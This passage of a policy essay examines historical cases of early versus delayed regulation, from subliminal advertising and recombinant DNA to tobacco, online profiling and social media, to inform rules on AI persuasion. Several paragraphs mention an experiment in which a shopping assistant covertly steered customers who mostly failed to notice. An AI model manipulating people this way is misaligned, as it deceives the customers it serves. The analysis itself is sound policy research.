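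Governments kept making rules against subliminal advertising after Vicary's claim was discredited. In 1958 a Canadian broadcaster flashed a message telling viewers to telephone the station. It appeared 352 times during one programme, but calls did not rise, according to The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?*, a popular column. In 1962 Vicary admitted that his data were "too small to be meaningful" (Discover, *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*). Hong Kong nevertheless banned the technique in its *Television (Advertising) Regulations* (1964). In a 1974 notice, the FCC declared it contrary to the public interest after stations broadcast a toy advertisement containing a hidden "GET IT" (Schiller, 1982–83, *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*). American broadcasting rules still referred to that notice in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Subliminal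 perception* (2025).

Later laboratory work found that hidden messages can have small effects under narrow conditions. In *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, Strahan, Spencer and Zanna found that hidden words related to thirst made a drink advertisement more persuasive, but only to people who were already thirsty. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) got a similar result in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* by flashing the name of a brand of iced tea. In *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013) point out that such studies may have underestimated how much participants consciously saw. In their first experiment, people recognised a brand's name about 25 milliseconds faster five seconds after seeing its logo for 17 milliseconds, near the limit of awareness, but this does not show that the logo would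 make them buy anything.

Even the effect on thirsty people may not be real. In *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, Huestegge saw hints of it in an experiment with 230 people, but found no effect on choice in a second experiment with 146 people that focused on thirsty participants.

The ban on subliminal advertising cost almost nothing because the technique barely worked, so it is a poor guide to what a ban on AI persuasion would cost. A shop whose assistant steered customers as effectively as the one in Salvi and colleagues' experiment would resist losing the income. Lawmakers today also have large randomized experiments to draw on, whereas lawmakers in 1957 had one unverified claim.

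The wording of the old rules on subliminal advertising also limits their use as a model. Hong Kong defined such advertising as material shown too briefly for a person to consciously perceive it. When a chatbot steers a customer, the customer can read every word but doesn't see the purpose. The EU's AI Act goes beyond the 1950s idea of subliminal influence by also banning certain manipulative techniques.

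### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, usually to copy it inside bacteria. When the technique became practical in 1973, some scientists using it worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from, say, a tumor virus might escape a laboratory and infect people. Nobody had fallen ill. The scientists could describe how an accident might happen but had no good way to estimate its probability.

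In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

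The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to sealed facilities, and banned a few experiments. Laboratories that took NIH money had to follow them, while private companies could do so voluntarily.

Few people outside research depended on the technique. Genentech, the first company built around it, was founded only in 1976. The restrictions did hold scientists back, but mostly temporarily. The pause lasted about seven months, and the guidelines then slowed some projects for several years. In 1978 a Harvard group trying to copy the human insulin gene took its experiments to a military laboratory in England because the work required the highest level of containment. Genentech and its academic partners assembled their insulin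 genes chemically, which the guidelines restricted far less, and got bacteria to produce human insulin that same year.

The NIH revised the guidelines as evidence came in. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Government scientists then put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and found it far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH began loosening its rules at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions.

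The early limits on recombinant DNA research are often described as a success, and they deserve credit for how quickly they were corrected. But we can't tell from the record whether the precautions prevented any accidents, because none would have happened if the research was never dangerous. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause on some of the experiments and later called the whole episode an overreaction. Other critics object that the people with the most to gain from the research wrote the rules, and that the 1975 Asilomar meeting set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

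The conditions that made revision easy were also unusual. Relatively few laboratories did the work, one funder had leverage over many of them, and researchers could settle the main uncertainty by experiment. AI developers do not depend on a public funder in this way, and researchers would need data that companies hold to settle by experiment whether persuasion harms customers.

### Genetic discrimination

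The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids health insurers from using genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge. It also forbids employers from using genetic information in hiring, firing or promotion, and in most circumstances from asking for it. Genetic information includes family medical history as well as test results.

Congress had few documented cases of genetic discrimination. In the best known, a railway company had secretly tested the blood of workers who claimed to have injured their wrists on the job, looking for a genetic trait that might explain the injuries. The company settled with the government for $2.2 million in 2002 under older disability law. People also said they were avoiding genetic tests and medical research because they feared the results would make them lose a job or insurance. That fear could do harm whether or not it was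 justified, which gave lawmakers a further reason to act that did not depend on proving discrimination.

The first version of the bill dates from 1995, so the Act took 13 years to pass. It was still early, because health insurers made little use of genetic tests, most states had already restricted that use, and hardly any employer had a reason to defend the tests. The Senate passed the bill by 95 votes to 0 and the House by 414 to 1.

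The Act imposed low costs partly because it left out the businesses most likely to object. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, where a customer who knows about a serious inherited disease has a strong reason to buy a large policy. Florida extended protection to all three in 2020, but Congress has not.

Workers have filed a few hundred complaints a year under the Act, out of the tens of thousands of employment discrimination complaints the federal government receives annually. The low number could mean that the law deters employers, that few employers ever wanted to discriminate, or that workers seldom find out. Nobody has good data to distinguish between these explanations. The first case to reach a jury, in 2015, involved an Atlanta warehouse company that had taken cheek swabs from two employees to find out who was leaving feces around the building. The jury awarded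 the employees over $2 million, which a legal cap later reduced. The Act's wording covered the test, although the test had nothing to do with disease and lawmakers had surely never imagined such a case.

Since 2014 the Affordable Care Act has stopped most health insurers from charging more for any health condition, so the insurance provisions of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) matter less than they did. GINA also seems to have done little to reduce public fear of genetic discrimination, since surveys years later found that most Americans had never heard of it. Even so, it is hard to identify anyone GINA stopped from doing something useful, and it set the rules before insurers and employers could build genetic screening into their business.

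### The Locomotive Acts

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 is the usual example of an early rule that went wrong. It limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag in 1878 and shortened the distance to 20 yards, but the restrictions applied to light vehicles until November 1896.

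The harms behind the law were observable. Heavy steam engines damaged roads, frightened horses and occasionally blew up. Manufacturers and farmers already depended on these engines for threshing and haulage, so the rule was early mainly for cars, which did not yet exist. Lawmakers wrote the Act for machines weighing many tons, but it applied to any vehicle not propelled by an animal. In 1881 a court held that this included a steam-powered tricycle, which lacked most of the dangers of the heavy engines.

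The red flag probably delayed motoring in Britain less than popular accounts often claim. Karl Benz patented his petrol car in Germany in 1886, and French firms began selling cars regularly around 1891, so even without the Acts, British motorists would have had little to buy before the 1890s. Given these dates, the Acts probably delayed petrol cars by about five years, and by ten at most. The United States had no comparable national law, and its car industry also began only in the mid-1890s.

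British investors founded the Daimler company in January 1896, while the restrictions were still in force, presumably because they expected Parliament to lift them. By 1913 Britain was making more cars than Germany, which had never had a red flag law, though fewer than France and far fewer than the United States. French manufacturers probably gained from their head start.

The harm to steam vehicles is harder to judge. For three decades, light steam carriages in Britain could not legally go faster than walking pace. Without that limit, some inventors might have found a market for them. But steam coach services had already failed in the 1830s, decades before the Acts, facing high road tolls and competition from railways.

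### How often are early alarms false?

Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precautionary rules had presented as false alarms, and agreed with the critics on four. The critics argue that acting on weak evidence leads governments to regulate trivial or imaginary risks. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested this argument by collecting such cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Hansen and Tickner later set out the whole list for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

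Their definition has two parts. A government must have taken measures against a suspected risk, and later evidence must show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not real. They checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies, then national ones, then individual studies. Their list divides as follows:

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
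| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 |
| Nobody regulated the alleged risk | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The rule reduced one risk but could create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The accepted false alarms were the American swine flu vaccination program of 1976, the warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 government decision to have farmers plant extra corn against a blight that did little damage when it returned. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved restricting a product. The other two were emergency programs, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a government limits a new technology.

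Some of these mistakes had serious consequences. The government vaccinated 40 million Americans against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and suspended the program after reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. By mid-December 1976 officials had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The program cost more than $120 million to run, and compensation and legal costs probably added about $100 million. The harm was harder to see with food irradiation. Regulators approved no new uses for well over a decade while contaminated food kept making people ill, though better hygiene could also have prevented much of that illness.

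The main published objection comes from Cox (2007), who argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that Hansen and colleagues called risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Cox says, for example, that they treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could classify an imaginary risk as real. Some of their verdicts support the complaint. For instance, they count monosodium glutamate, a flavor enhancer that American regulators consider generally safe, as a real risk.

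The standards of proof are also uneven. A case counts as a false alarm only if scientists are confident that there was no harm, and cases with weaker evidence of safety count as unsettled. Among the cases classed as either real risks or false alarms, four of 32 were false alarms, or one in eight. If the unsettled cases were included and half of them proved harmless, the share would be 20 of 64, or nearly a third. That calculation favors the critics, because some of the unsettled risks may never have prompted regulation. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently but maintain that genuine false alarms are rare.

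Neither fraction measures how often early rules are mistaken, because the list contains only rules that somebody had publicly attacked. Critics probably picked the most embarrassing examples, so their low success rate does suggest that they allege false alarms too often. But the list would omit any needless rule that nobody attacked. Bans on subliminal advertising arguably meet Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm, but they are not on the list because the search covered health and the environment. The definition also leaves out harm from scares that don't lead to regulation. Hansen and Tickner excluded the false claim that a childhood vaccine causes autism because no government restricted the vaccine, although vaccination rates in Britain fell.

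Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can catch over-regulation quickly, so its effects are likely to be shorter-lived than those of failing to act. Their examples give mixed support. Officials knew within a year that swine flu had not returned, but the saccharin label stayed until 2000, 23 years after Congress required it.

### What made early rules cheap or costly?

| | What people knew | Who depended on it | Cost of the rule | Revision |
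|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal advertising | One unverified claim | Almost nobody | Almost none | None needed; bans remain |
| Recombinant DNA | A plausible danger, no cases | Research laboratories | Delays of months to a few years | Repeated loosening from 1978 |
| Genetic discrimination | A few cases and widespread fear | Almost nobody | Small | Little change |
| Locomotive Acts | Visible harm from heavy engines | Makers and users of steam engines | Probably about five years' delay to cars; unknown for steam | Partial in 1878, major in 1896 |

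A writer chose these four famous cases already knowing their outcomes, so they cannot show how often early regulation succeeds, or that any feature of a rule caused its result. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rules, either. Hundreds of forgotten early rules might show a different pattern. The cases are more useful for identifying ways an early rule can become expensive.

The cost of regulating a practice early depends only partly on how many people already rely on it. Nobody relied on cars in 1865, but the Locomotive Acts still held them back for several years. A rule that doesn't harm today's businesses can still block a product that no one has invented yet. The people who would have bought or sold that product cannot lobby against the rule, so this loss is as hard to see as the harm from a persuasive chatbot.

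A rule's breadth seems to matter more. American broadcasters gave up only one advertising technique. Congress restricted what insurers and employers could do with genetic information but left doctors and researchers free to run the tests. The Locomotive Acts limited the speed of every powered vehicle, which removed most of the benefit of owning a car. These cases suggest that a rule against concealing who pays for an AI's recommendation would probably prevent fewer useful applications than a rule against chatbots that try to change people's minds, which could also restrict a chatbot that helps people stop smoking. However, firms can redesign their products to avoid a narrow rule, as Genentech legally did with its insulin genes.

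A mistaken restriction does less damage when substitutes exist. Hansen and Tickner note that food producers could improve hygiene instead of irradiating food. A shop barred from secretly steering customers could still advertise openly, though it would earn less if secret steering works better.

Revision mattered most for burdensome rules. The NIH could rewrite its own guidelines and had an expert committee to review them, while British motorists had to wait for an Act of Parliament. Scientists also helped the NIH by running experiments on the danger its guidelines addressed. Broadcasters had little reason to revisit the subliminal ban, because almost nobody wanted to use the technique. A rule on AI persuasion would be more like the NIH's DNA guidelines, since sellers would want to use what it restricted and the systems would keep changing. Unless regulators could keep collecting evidence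 while the rule was in force, they might find it as hard to tell whether the rule was still needed as it had been to detect the harm.

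## What happened when regulators waited?

Cigarette advertising, television advertising to children, online profiling and social media for minors were all large businesses before lawmakers restricted them, and Congress never passed the profiling law that a federal agency had requested. In the table, the figure after each date is the size of the business at the time. For cigarettes, this is the number Americans smoked in a year. For the others, it is the annual revenue of all US television advertising, all US internet advertising, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The dollar figures are not adjusted for inflation.

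| | First credible warning | First strong evidence | First binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette advertising | 1950: 370 billion cigarettes | 1954: 370 billion | Warning on packs, 1966: 540 billion; broadcast ban, 1971: 555 billion |
| Television advertising to children | 1970: $3.6 billion | 1978: $9 billion | Time limits, 1990: $28 billion |
| Online profiling | 1999: $4.6 billion | Proof of misuse, 2018: $107 billion | No general federal law; $259 billion in 2024 |
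| Social media and minors | 2017: $41 billion | Still disputed | Australia's minimum age, 2025: $201 billion |

Some of these dates are debatable. German researchers, for example, linked smoking to lung cancer before the Second World War, though few people elsewhere noticed.

### Cigarette advertising

In 1950 British and American researchers asked patients about their smoking and found that those with lung cancer had smoked far more than the others. Such studies can mislead because sick people may remember their habits differently. In 1954 two larger studies avoided that problem by asking men about their smoking first and then recording who died. Smokers died at much higher rates. The US government did not officially conclude that smoking causes lung cancer until the Surgeon General's report of January 1964.

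Within months, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, then issued a rule requiring health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. In 1965, Congress replaced the rule with a law that required only a mild warning on packs and stopped the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969.

In 1967 the FCC, the US broadcasting regulator, decided that stations carrying cigarette commercials also had to give free time to anti-smoking messages. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7% between 1967 and 1970. Congress then banned cigarette commercials from television and radio from January 2, 1971, which also ended the stations' duty to broadcast anti-smoking messages. Consumption per adult rose by about 4% over the next three years. The ban removed the industry's most visible opposition, but other things changed in those years, so it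 may not have caused the rise. Cigarette companies' spending on advertising and promotion fell from about $360 million in 1970 to $250 million in 1971. By 1975 it had returned to roughly its earlier level after inflation, with most of the money going to print, billboards and promotions.

Later research suggests that bans on only some kinds of advertising do little because companies move their spending elsewhere. After a 1998 legal settlement removed tobacco billboards in the United States, companies spent more on promotion in shops and on magazines with many young readers, according to evidence presented to the Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health. In *Tobacco Advertising* (1999), Saffer and Chaloupka estimated that a broad European ban would reduce tobacco consumption by about 6.9%. They also compared 22 wealthy countries between 1970 and 1992 and found that comprehensive bans had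 a strong effect and limited ones had little. *Optimizing Tobacco Advertising Bans in Seven Latin American Countries* used estimates from a rapid evidence review that a partial ban reduces the share of people who smoke by 1% and a comprehensive ban reduces it by 9%.

Other researchers are less convinced. *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects* covers four reviews of advertising bans, none of which found clear reductions in smoking. *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence* concluded that there was too little evidence to estimate an effect. *The impact of tobacco control policies on smoking initiation* describes Blecher's study of 52 countries, in which even limited bans reduced consumption. Governments that ban all tobacco advertising often raise cigarette taxes too, and people in those countries may already be turning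 against smoking, so comparisons between countries can overstate the ban's effect. Comprehensive bans probably work better than partial ones, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

A rule on AI persuasion could have the same weakness as a partial ban. If it covered only sponsored recommendations in shopping assistants, sponsors could pay for mentions in general chatbots or companion apps instead.

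### Television advertising to children

In 1970 the campaign group Action for Children's Television petitioned the FCC about children's television. Its president, Peggy Charren, told Education Week (1982) that the petition led to a 1974 policy statement in which the FCC urged broadcasters to limit advertising to children. The statement was not binding. The broadcasters' own code limited advertising to 9.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays.

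The FTC went much further in 1978. By then, research had shown that young children often don't understand that a commercial is trying to sell them something. The FTC argued that advertising to such children was unfair even when it was accurate. It proposed banning all television advertising aimed at children under 8, and television advertising aimed at children under 12 for the sugary foods most likely to rot their teeth. Most of the people the assistant steered in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment also failed to recognize persuasion, though they were adults who could have learned to look for it.

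Food companies, toy makers, broadcasters and advertisers fought the proposal together, and some of the press joined them. In *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981), the FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, recalled a newspaper editorial that accepted the goal of getting children to eat less sugar but said the ban would turn the agency into "a great national nanny". Advertisers also sued and had Pertschuk disqualified for bias, but an appeals court soon reversed the decision.

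The proposal had weaknesses. Foote and Mnookin (1980), in *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade*, objected that the FTC relied mainly on "unfairness", which had few legal precedents, when it could have used the established and narrower concept of deception. The FTC had justified its 1964 cigarette rule with a broad definition of unfairness, which the law firm Collier Shannon Scott argues failed to keep the agency within its legal limits.

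Every three years, Congress had to renew the law that authorized the FTC's work, which gave opponents an opportunity. *The FTC in the 1980's* (Riegel, 1981) describes how businesses the FTC had investigated, including funeral homes and insurers, joined the campaign to have Congress cut back its powers. In May 1980 Congress passed the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, which barred the FTC from adopting the children's advertising rule on grounds of unfairness.

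The FTC dropped the proceeding in 1981. By then it had gathered 60,000 pages of expert testimony, according to CatholicPhilly's *A long history of advertising to kids* (2017). Its staff still believed that young children could not evaluate advertising but saw no workable remedy. Children under 6 were a minority of the audience for almost every program they watched, so a ban would have either missed most of the commercials they saw or removed advertising from programs watched mainly by older people.

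In 1984 the FCC dropped its guidelines on advertising time. Congress did not set binding limits for children's programs until 1990, when it allowed 10.5 minutes of advertising an hour on weekends and 12 on weekdays. These limits were slightly looser than the broadcasters' own code had been in the 1970s, and they did not address children's inability to recognize persuasion.

### Online profiling

In the late 1990s, companies that placed advertisements on thousands of websites began recording which pages each visitor viewed, so they could infer the visitor's interests and choose advertisements to match. Most visitors had never heard of these companies. The FTC's *Online Profiling* described the practice to Congress in June 2000 and cited an estimate of $4.6 billion for American internet advertising in 1999.

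A month later the FTC sent Congress its recommendations in the second part of *Online Profiling* (2000). A group of advertising networks that made up over 90% of the business had offered to regulate themselves by telling people about profiling and letting them opt out. Their combined share made self-regulation look more plausible than it would have with only a few firms. The FTC praised the plan but also asked Congress to pass a law, reasoning that legislation would guarantee compliance. The commissioners voted 4 to 1 for the report. *Industry Reacts to FTC Online Profiling Report* (InternetNews) described the industry as delighted and privacy advocates as furious.

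Earlier that year, an FTC report, *Privacy Online*, had also called for legislation. The dissenter, Orson Swindle, had reasonably objected that it did not weigh the costs of a privacy law against the benefits. The commissioners knew that consumers worried about privacy, but they had little evidence that profiling had hurt anyone.

Congress did not pass the law. In 2001 a new FTC chairman said it was too early for broad privacy legislation and that the agency would enforce existing laws instead. By 2003 the self-regulatory group had shrunk to two full members. Its opt-out was stored as a browser cookie, so people who cleared their cookies to protect their privacy also erased their opt-out.

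Twenty-five years after the FTC's request, Congress still had not passed a general law on commercial profiling, although bills came close in 2022 and 2024. Federal law covered particular subjects, such as medical records and data about children under 13, while about 20 states had adopted broader privacy laws. European governments passed laws, but only after tracking had become the basis of a large industry.

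The best-known misuse became public in 2018, when news organizations reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz. The firm had hoped to use the data to persuade voters, but nobody has shown that it changed an election.

American states later pursued Meta under general laws against deceiving consumers. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. The judge relied on 26 deceptive statements made over more than 11 years, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, for example, Facebook promised to tell users when apps had misused their data, but told them about only two apps out of thousands. Meta objected that the state never showed that any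 New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. The company has signaled that it will appeal, which could take three or four years.

The judge could impose a penalty without measuring each user's loss because the law allows up to $5,000 per violation, and the jury had found nearly 44 million violations. But the case punished Meta for false statements about how it handled data. A company that profiled people and described the profiling accurately would have been much harder to sue.

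### Social media and minors

Researchers still disagree about whether social media has caused the rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers. In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge popularized the observation that the rise began around the time most teenagers got smartphones. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. An average association that small could still hide serious harm to a minority.

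Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared American colleges that got Facebook earlier with those that got it later, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. This is better evidence of cause and effect, but it concerns college students in the mid-2000s, using a much simpler product. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in late 2023 that research had not shown that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

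Experiments that ask individuals to quit social media cannot fully show how it affects teenagers, because a teenager who quits alone loses contact with friends who stay. The effect might be better or worse if everyone quit together. Companies had some of the missing information. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal Meta research that had found Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies.

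Australia acted before the dispute was settled. Since December 10, 2025, it has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account fell from 52.4% just before the ban to 42.1% in March and April 2026, according to surveys by the country's online safety regulator (EconoTimes, *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*, 2026). But 81.5% had still used one of the platforms in the previous four weeks. The law restricts accounts, so some of that use may have been legal, such as watching videos without logging in.

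The government concluded that platforms were doing too little. *Australia proposes stronger enforcement and higher penalties for U-16 social media law* (Telecompaper) reports a plan to double the maximum penalties and let the regulator demand evidence of what companies had done to keep children out. In December 2026 the responsible minister said that tougher penalties had made companies lock out more teenagers, according to Reuters' *Australia says strong-arming social media firms is starting to work* (2026). Court challenges to the law were due to be heard in November. It is too soon to know whether the ban has improved anyone's mental health, and because it started nationwide at once, researchers have no unaffected group of Australian children for comparison.

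In the United States, the main pressure in 2026 came from lawsuits:

- In Los Angeles a jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said that she had become addicted to social media as a child. It found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable. Meta appealed in July, as the Associated Press reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).
- In New Mexico, in a separate case from the one about privacy, a jury in March ordered Meta to pay $375 million for harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation. In August a judge added $567 million and ordered changes that included, according to AsiaOne's *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), a limit of 90 hours a month for minors and restrictions on AI chatbots. Meta said it would appeal.
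- Also in August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by nearly all the states, without admitting wrongdoing. The maximum is about a month of its 2025 revenue.

*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta must limit teenagers' access at night, hide "like" counts from them by default, and let an outside auditor inspect its data. About $5 billion of the settlement payment depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. The agreement does not restrict infinite scrolling, and the auditor's reports will probably stay confidential.

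Most of the later test cases brought by individuals ended in private settlements, including two against Snap in November. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial*, quotes a law professor who thinks the companies have decent defenses, since plaintiffs can rarely show that a specific feature harmed them, but don't trust juries to accept those defenses. Settlements compensate some families, but they leave causation undecided and keep internal documents out of court.

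A settlement can also strengthen a company's position. More than 1,600 school districts have sued social media companies. Boninger (2026), in *Taken for a Googley Ride*, criticizes a Kentucky district's settlement with Google for entrenching Google's products in the schools and releasing the company from liability for future harm.

### Where waiting helped

Waiting produced the most useful knowledge about cigarettes between 1950 and 1954, when better studies largely answered the objection that smokers and non-smokers might remember differently. Evidence from the next ten years did not change the basic finding. Comparisons of countries with different rules later showed regulators that companies shift money from banned to permitted advertising. Regulators could not have learned this if every government had waited.

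The FTC also learned from the children's advertising proceeding that a rule based on the share of young viewers would have worked badly, after proposing one and holding hearings. But Congress made little use of this lesson. Lawmakers already knew enough in 1974 to write the 1990 limits, so this delay brought weaker protection without a better-aimed rule.

The delay over online profiling is harder to judge. A law written in 2000 would have dealt with banner ads and cookies, and could have become outdated when people began using smartphones. It might also have raised costs for small websites that depended on advertising. But the FTC wanted general duties, such as telling people about data collection and giving them a choice, which would probably have applied to later technology too. Congress could also have amended the law. Many of the privacy laws that states later passed rest on the same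 ideas of notice and choice, so waiting did not lead them to a better approach.

Social media is the strongest argument for waiting. The United States acted early in one respect, with a 1998 law requiring parental consent before websites collect personal data from children under 13. Most platforms responded by setting a minimum age of 13, and many younger children lied about their age. Lawmakers in 1998 could not have written rules about "like" counts or late-night phone notifications, which did not yet exist, but the obligations of 2026 deal with those features directly.

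But regulators could have known much of this earlier. The 2021 disclosures came from company documents that a former employee had copied, and the lawsuits revealed more. Regulators with legal access to internal research might have written similar rules several years sooner. Such access might also help them regulate AI persuasion sooner if sellers test which instructions steer the most customers and keep the results private.

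### What the delay on smoking cost

One argument for waiting is that late rules on smoking worked. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with about 11% in the early 2020s. Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that measures against smoking had prevented 8 million early deaths in the United States since 1964, and that smoking had killed 17.7 million Americans over the same period. Many of those people had started smoking before anyone could have warned them, so earlier rules would not have saved them all.

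The cost of delaying an advertising ban can be roughly estimated by multiplying three numbers:

deaths = cigarettes smoked during the delay × share that a ban would have prevented × deaths per cigarette

Americans smoked about 3.7 trillion cigarettes from 1964 to 1970, between the Surgeon General's report and the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising. Saffer and Chaloupka estimate that a broad advertising ban reduces smoking by 6.9%. Smoking killed about 480,000 Americans a year in the late 2000s, and Americans smoked around 600 billion cigarettes a year a generation earlier, which suggests about 0.8 deaths per million cigarettes. Together, these figures suggest that a broad ban in 1964 would have prevented about 200,000 deaths. If the delay is counted from 1954, when strong evidence first appeared, Americans smoked about 8.2 trillion cigarettes before the broadcast ban, and the estimate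 rises to about 450,000 deaths.

These figures are rough, and the effect of the ban is the weakest part of the calculation. With the 1% reduction estimated for a partial ban, the estimated death toll of waiting from 1964 falls to about 30,000, and if the sceptics are right that bans do nothing, it falls to zero. The calculation also assumes that a ban would have worked at once. It would probably have worked mainly by reducing the number of teenagers who started smoking, so it would have prevented less smoking in the 1960s and more in later decades.

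The delay in regulating tobacco went beyond advertising. In *The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence*, Flor, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) modelled 155 countries and estimated that there would have been about 100 million fewer smokers if all of them had adopted strict smoking bans, warnings, advertising bans and high cigarette prices in 2009. Because the estimate covers all these policies together, it is little guide to the effect of advertising bans alone, but it shows how much a few years can matter when a harm is this large.

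Delay also removed a legal option. In 1964 American courts gave advertising almost no protection as free speech, so Congress could probably have banned all cigarette advertising. The Supreme Court began protecting advertising in 1976, and in 2001 it struck down a state's limits on outdoor tobacco advertising. The United States still has no comprehensive ban on tobacco advertising.

Researchers can estimate the harm caused by waiting to regulate cigarettes because governments record deaths and smoking's share of them is roughly known. Nobody has a comparable figure for the harm done by a profiled advertisement, so 25 years of inaction on profiling could have harmed Americans a great deal or very little.

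## Does lock-in of business models make later regulation harder?

In all four cases of late regulation, the industry was already large when lawmakers tried to restrict it, and strong rules came slowly or not at all. The power problem predicts this, but the pattern does not prove that size caused the delay. As a rough test, the histories of drug advertising, online tracking, trans fats and telemarketing suggest that organized industries can delay a rule for decades. They also suggest that governments can end large, long-standing practices within a few years when people notice the harm or sellers can easily switch to something else.

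### How an early lead becomes hard to reverse

Economists' best-known model of lock-in comes from Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two technologies, A and B, each become more useful as more people adopt them. People choose between them one at a time, in random order. Some would pick A if both were equally popular, and others would pick B. Someone who prefers B will still choose A when

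r × (n_A − n_B) > d

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people already using each technology, r is the value that each existing user adds, and d is how much more this person would value B if both had equally many users. If r is 0.1 and d is 2, this person chooses A only if it leads by more than 20 users. Beyond that point everybody chooses A, so its lead keeps growing and B never recovers. Chance decides which technology gets ahead, so the winner may be the one that serves people worse in the long run.

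In the same example, correction requires a larger tax the longer it is delayed. When A leads by 21 users, a tax on A of slightly more than 0.1 would lead people who prefer B to choose it again. When A leads by 1,000, the tax would have to exceed 98. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily dislodge a technology once it has locked in.

Pierson (2000) argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that politics is especially prone to this kind of self-reinforcement, for four reasons. Political action usually succeeds only if many others join in, so people stay with the organizations that already exist. Laws and institutions bind everyone and are hard to change. Groups that gain power can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favor. And politics is so complicated that people often cannot tell which policy caused which result, and therefore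 don't correct mistakes.

Arthur's model does not fit a persuasive shopping assistant well, because a customer gains nothing when the assistant steers other customers. A shop might learn from past conversations which techniques sell best, but that is a weaker form of increasing returns. Pierson's reasons fit better, especially the last one, since most of the people steered in the book experiment did not notice.

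### Five obstacles to a late rule

The most obvious obstacle to later regulation is that once a practice pays salaries and supports a share price, a rule against it causes layoffs and losses, so officials hesitate. Sunk investment adds to the problem because a firm cannot recover what it has spent on specialized equipment or staff. It will keep using them as long as they cover their running costs, even if it would not make the same investment again.

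The firms that lose from a rule are also better organized than the people who gain. Suppose a practice costs 100 million customers a dollar a year each and earns the money for five firms. Each firm has $20 million a year at stake and will hire lobbyists to protect it, but hardly any customer will write a letter over a dollar. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in 1965. Firms can spend more on politics as they grow. Internet companies spent $50 million on lobbying in the United States in 2017, about three times as much as in 2009, according to Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*

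Customers may side with a firm against regulators. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes companies that enter a market without clear legal permission and try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond. In 2015, New York mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit the growth of ride-hailing services. Uber added a button to its app that showed users a 25-minute wait under the mayor's plan and then directed them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the plan.

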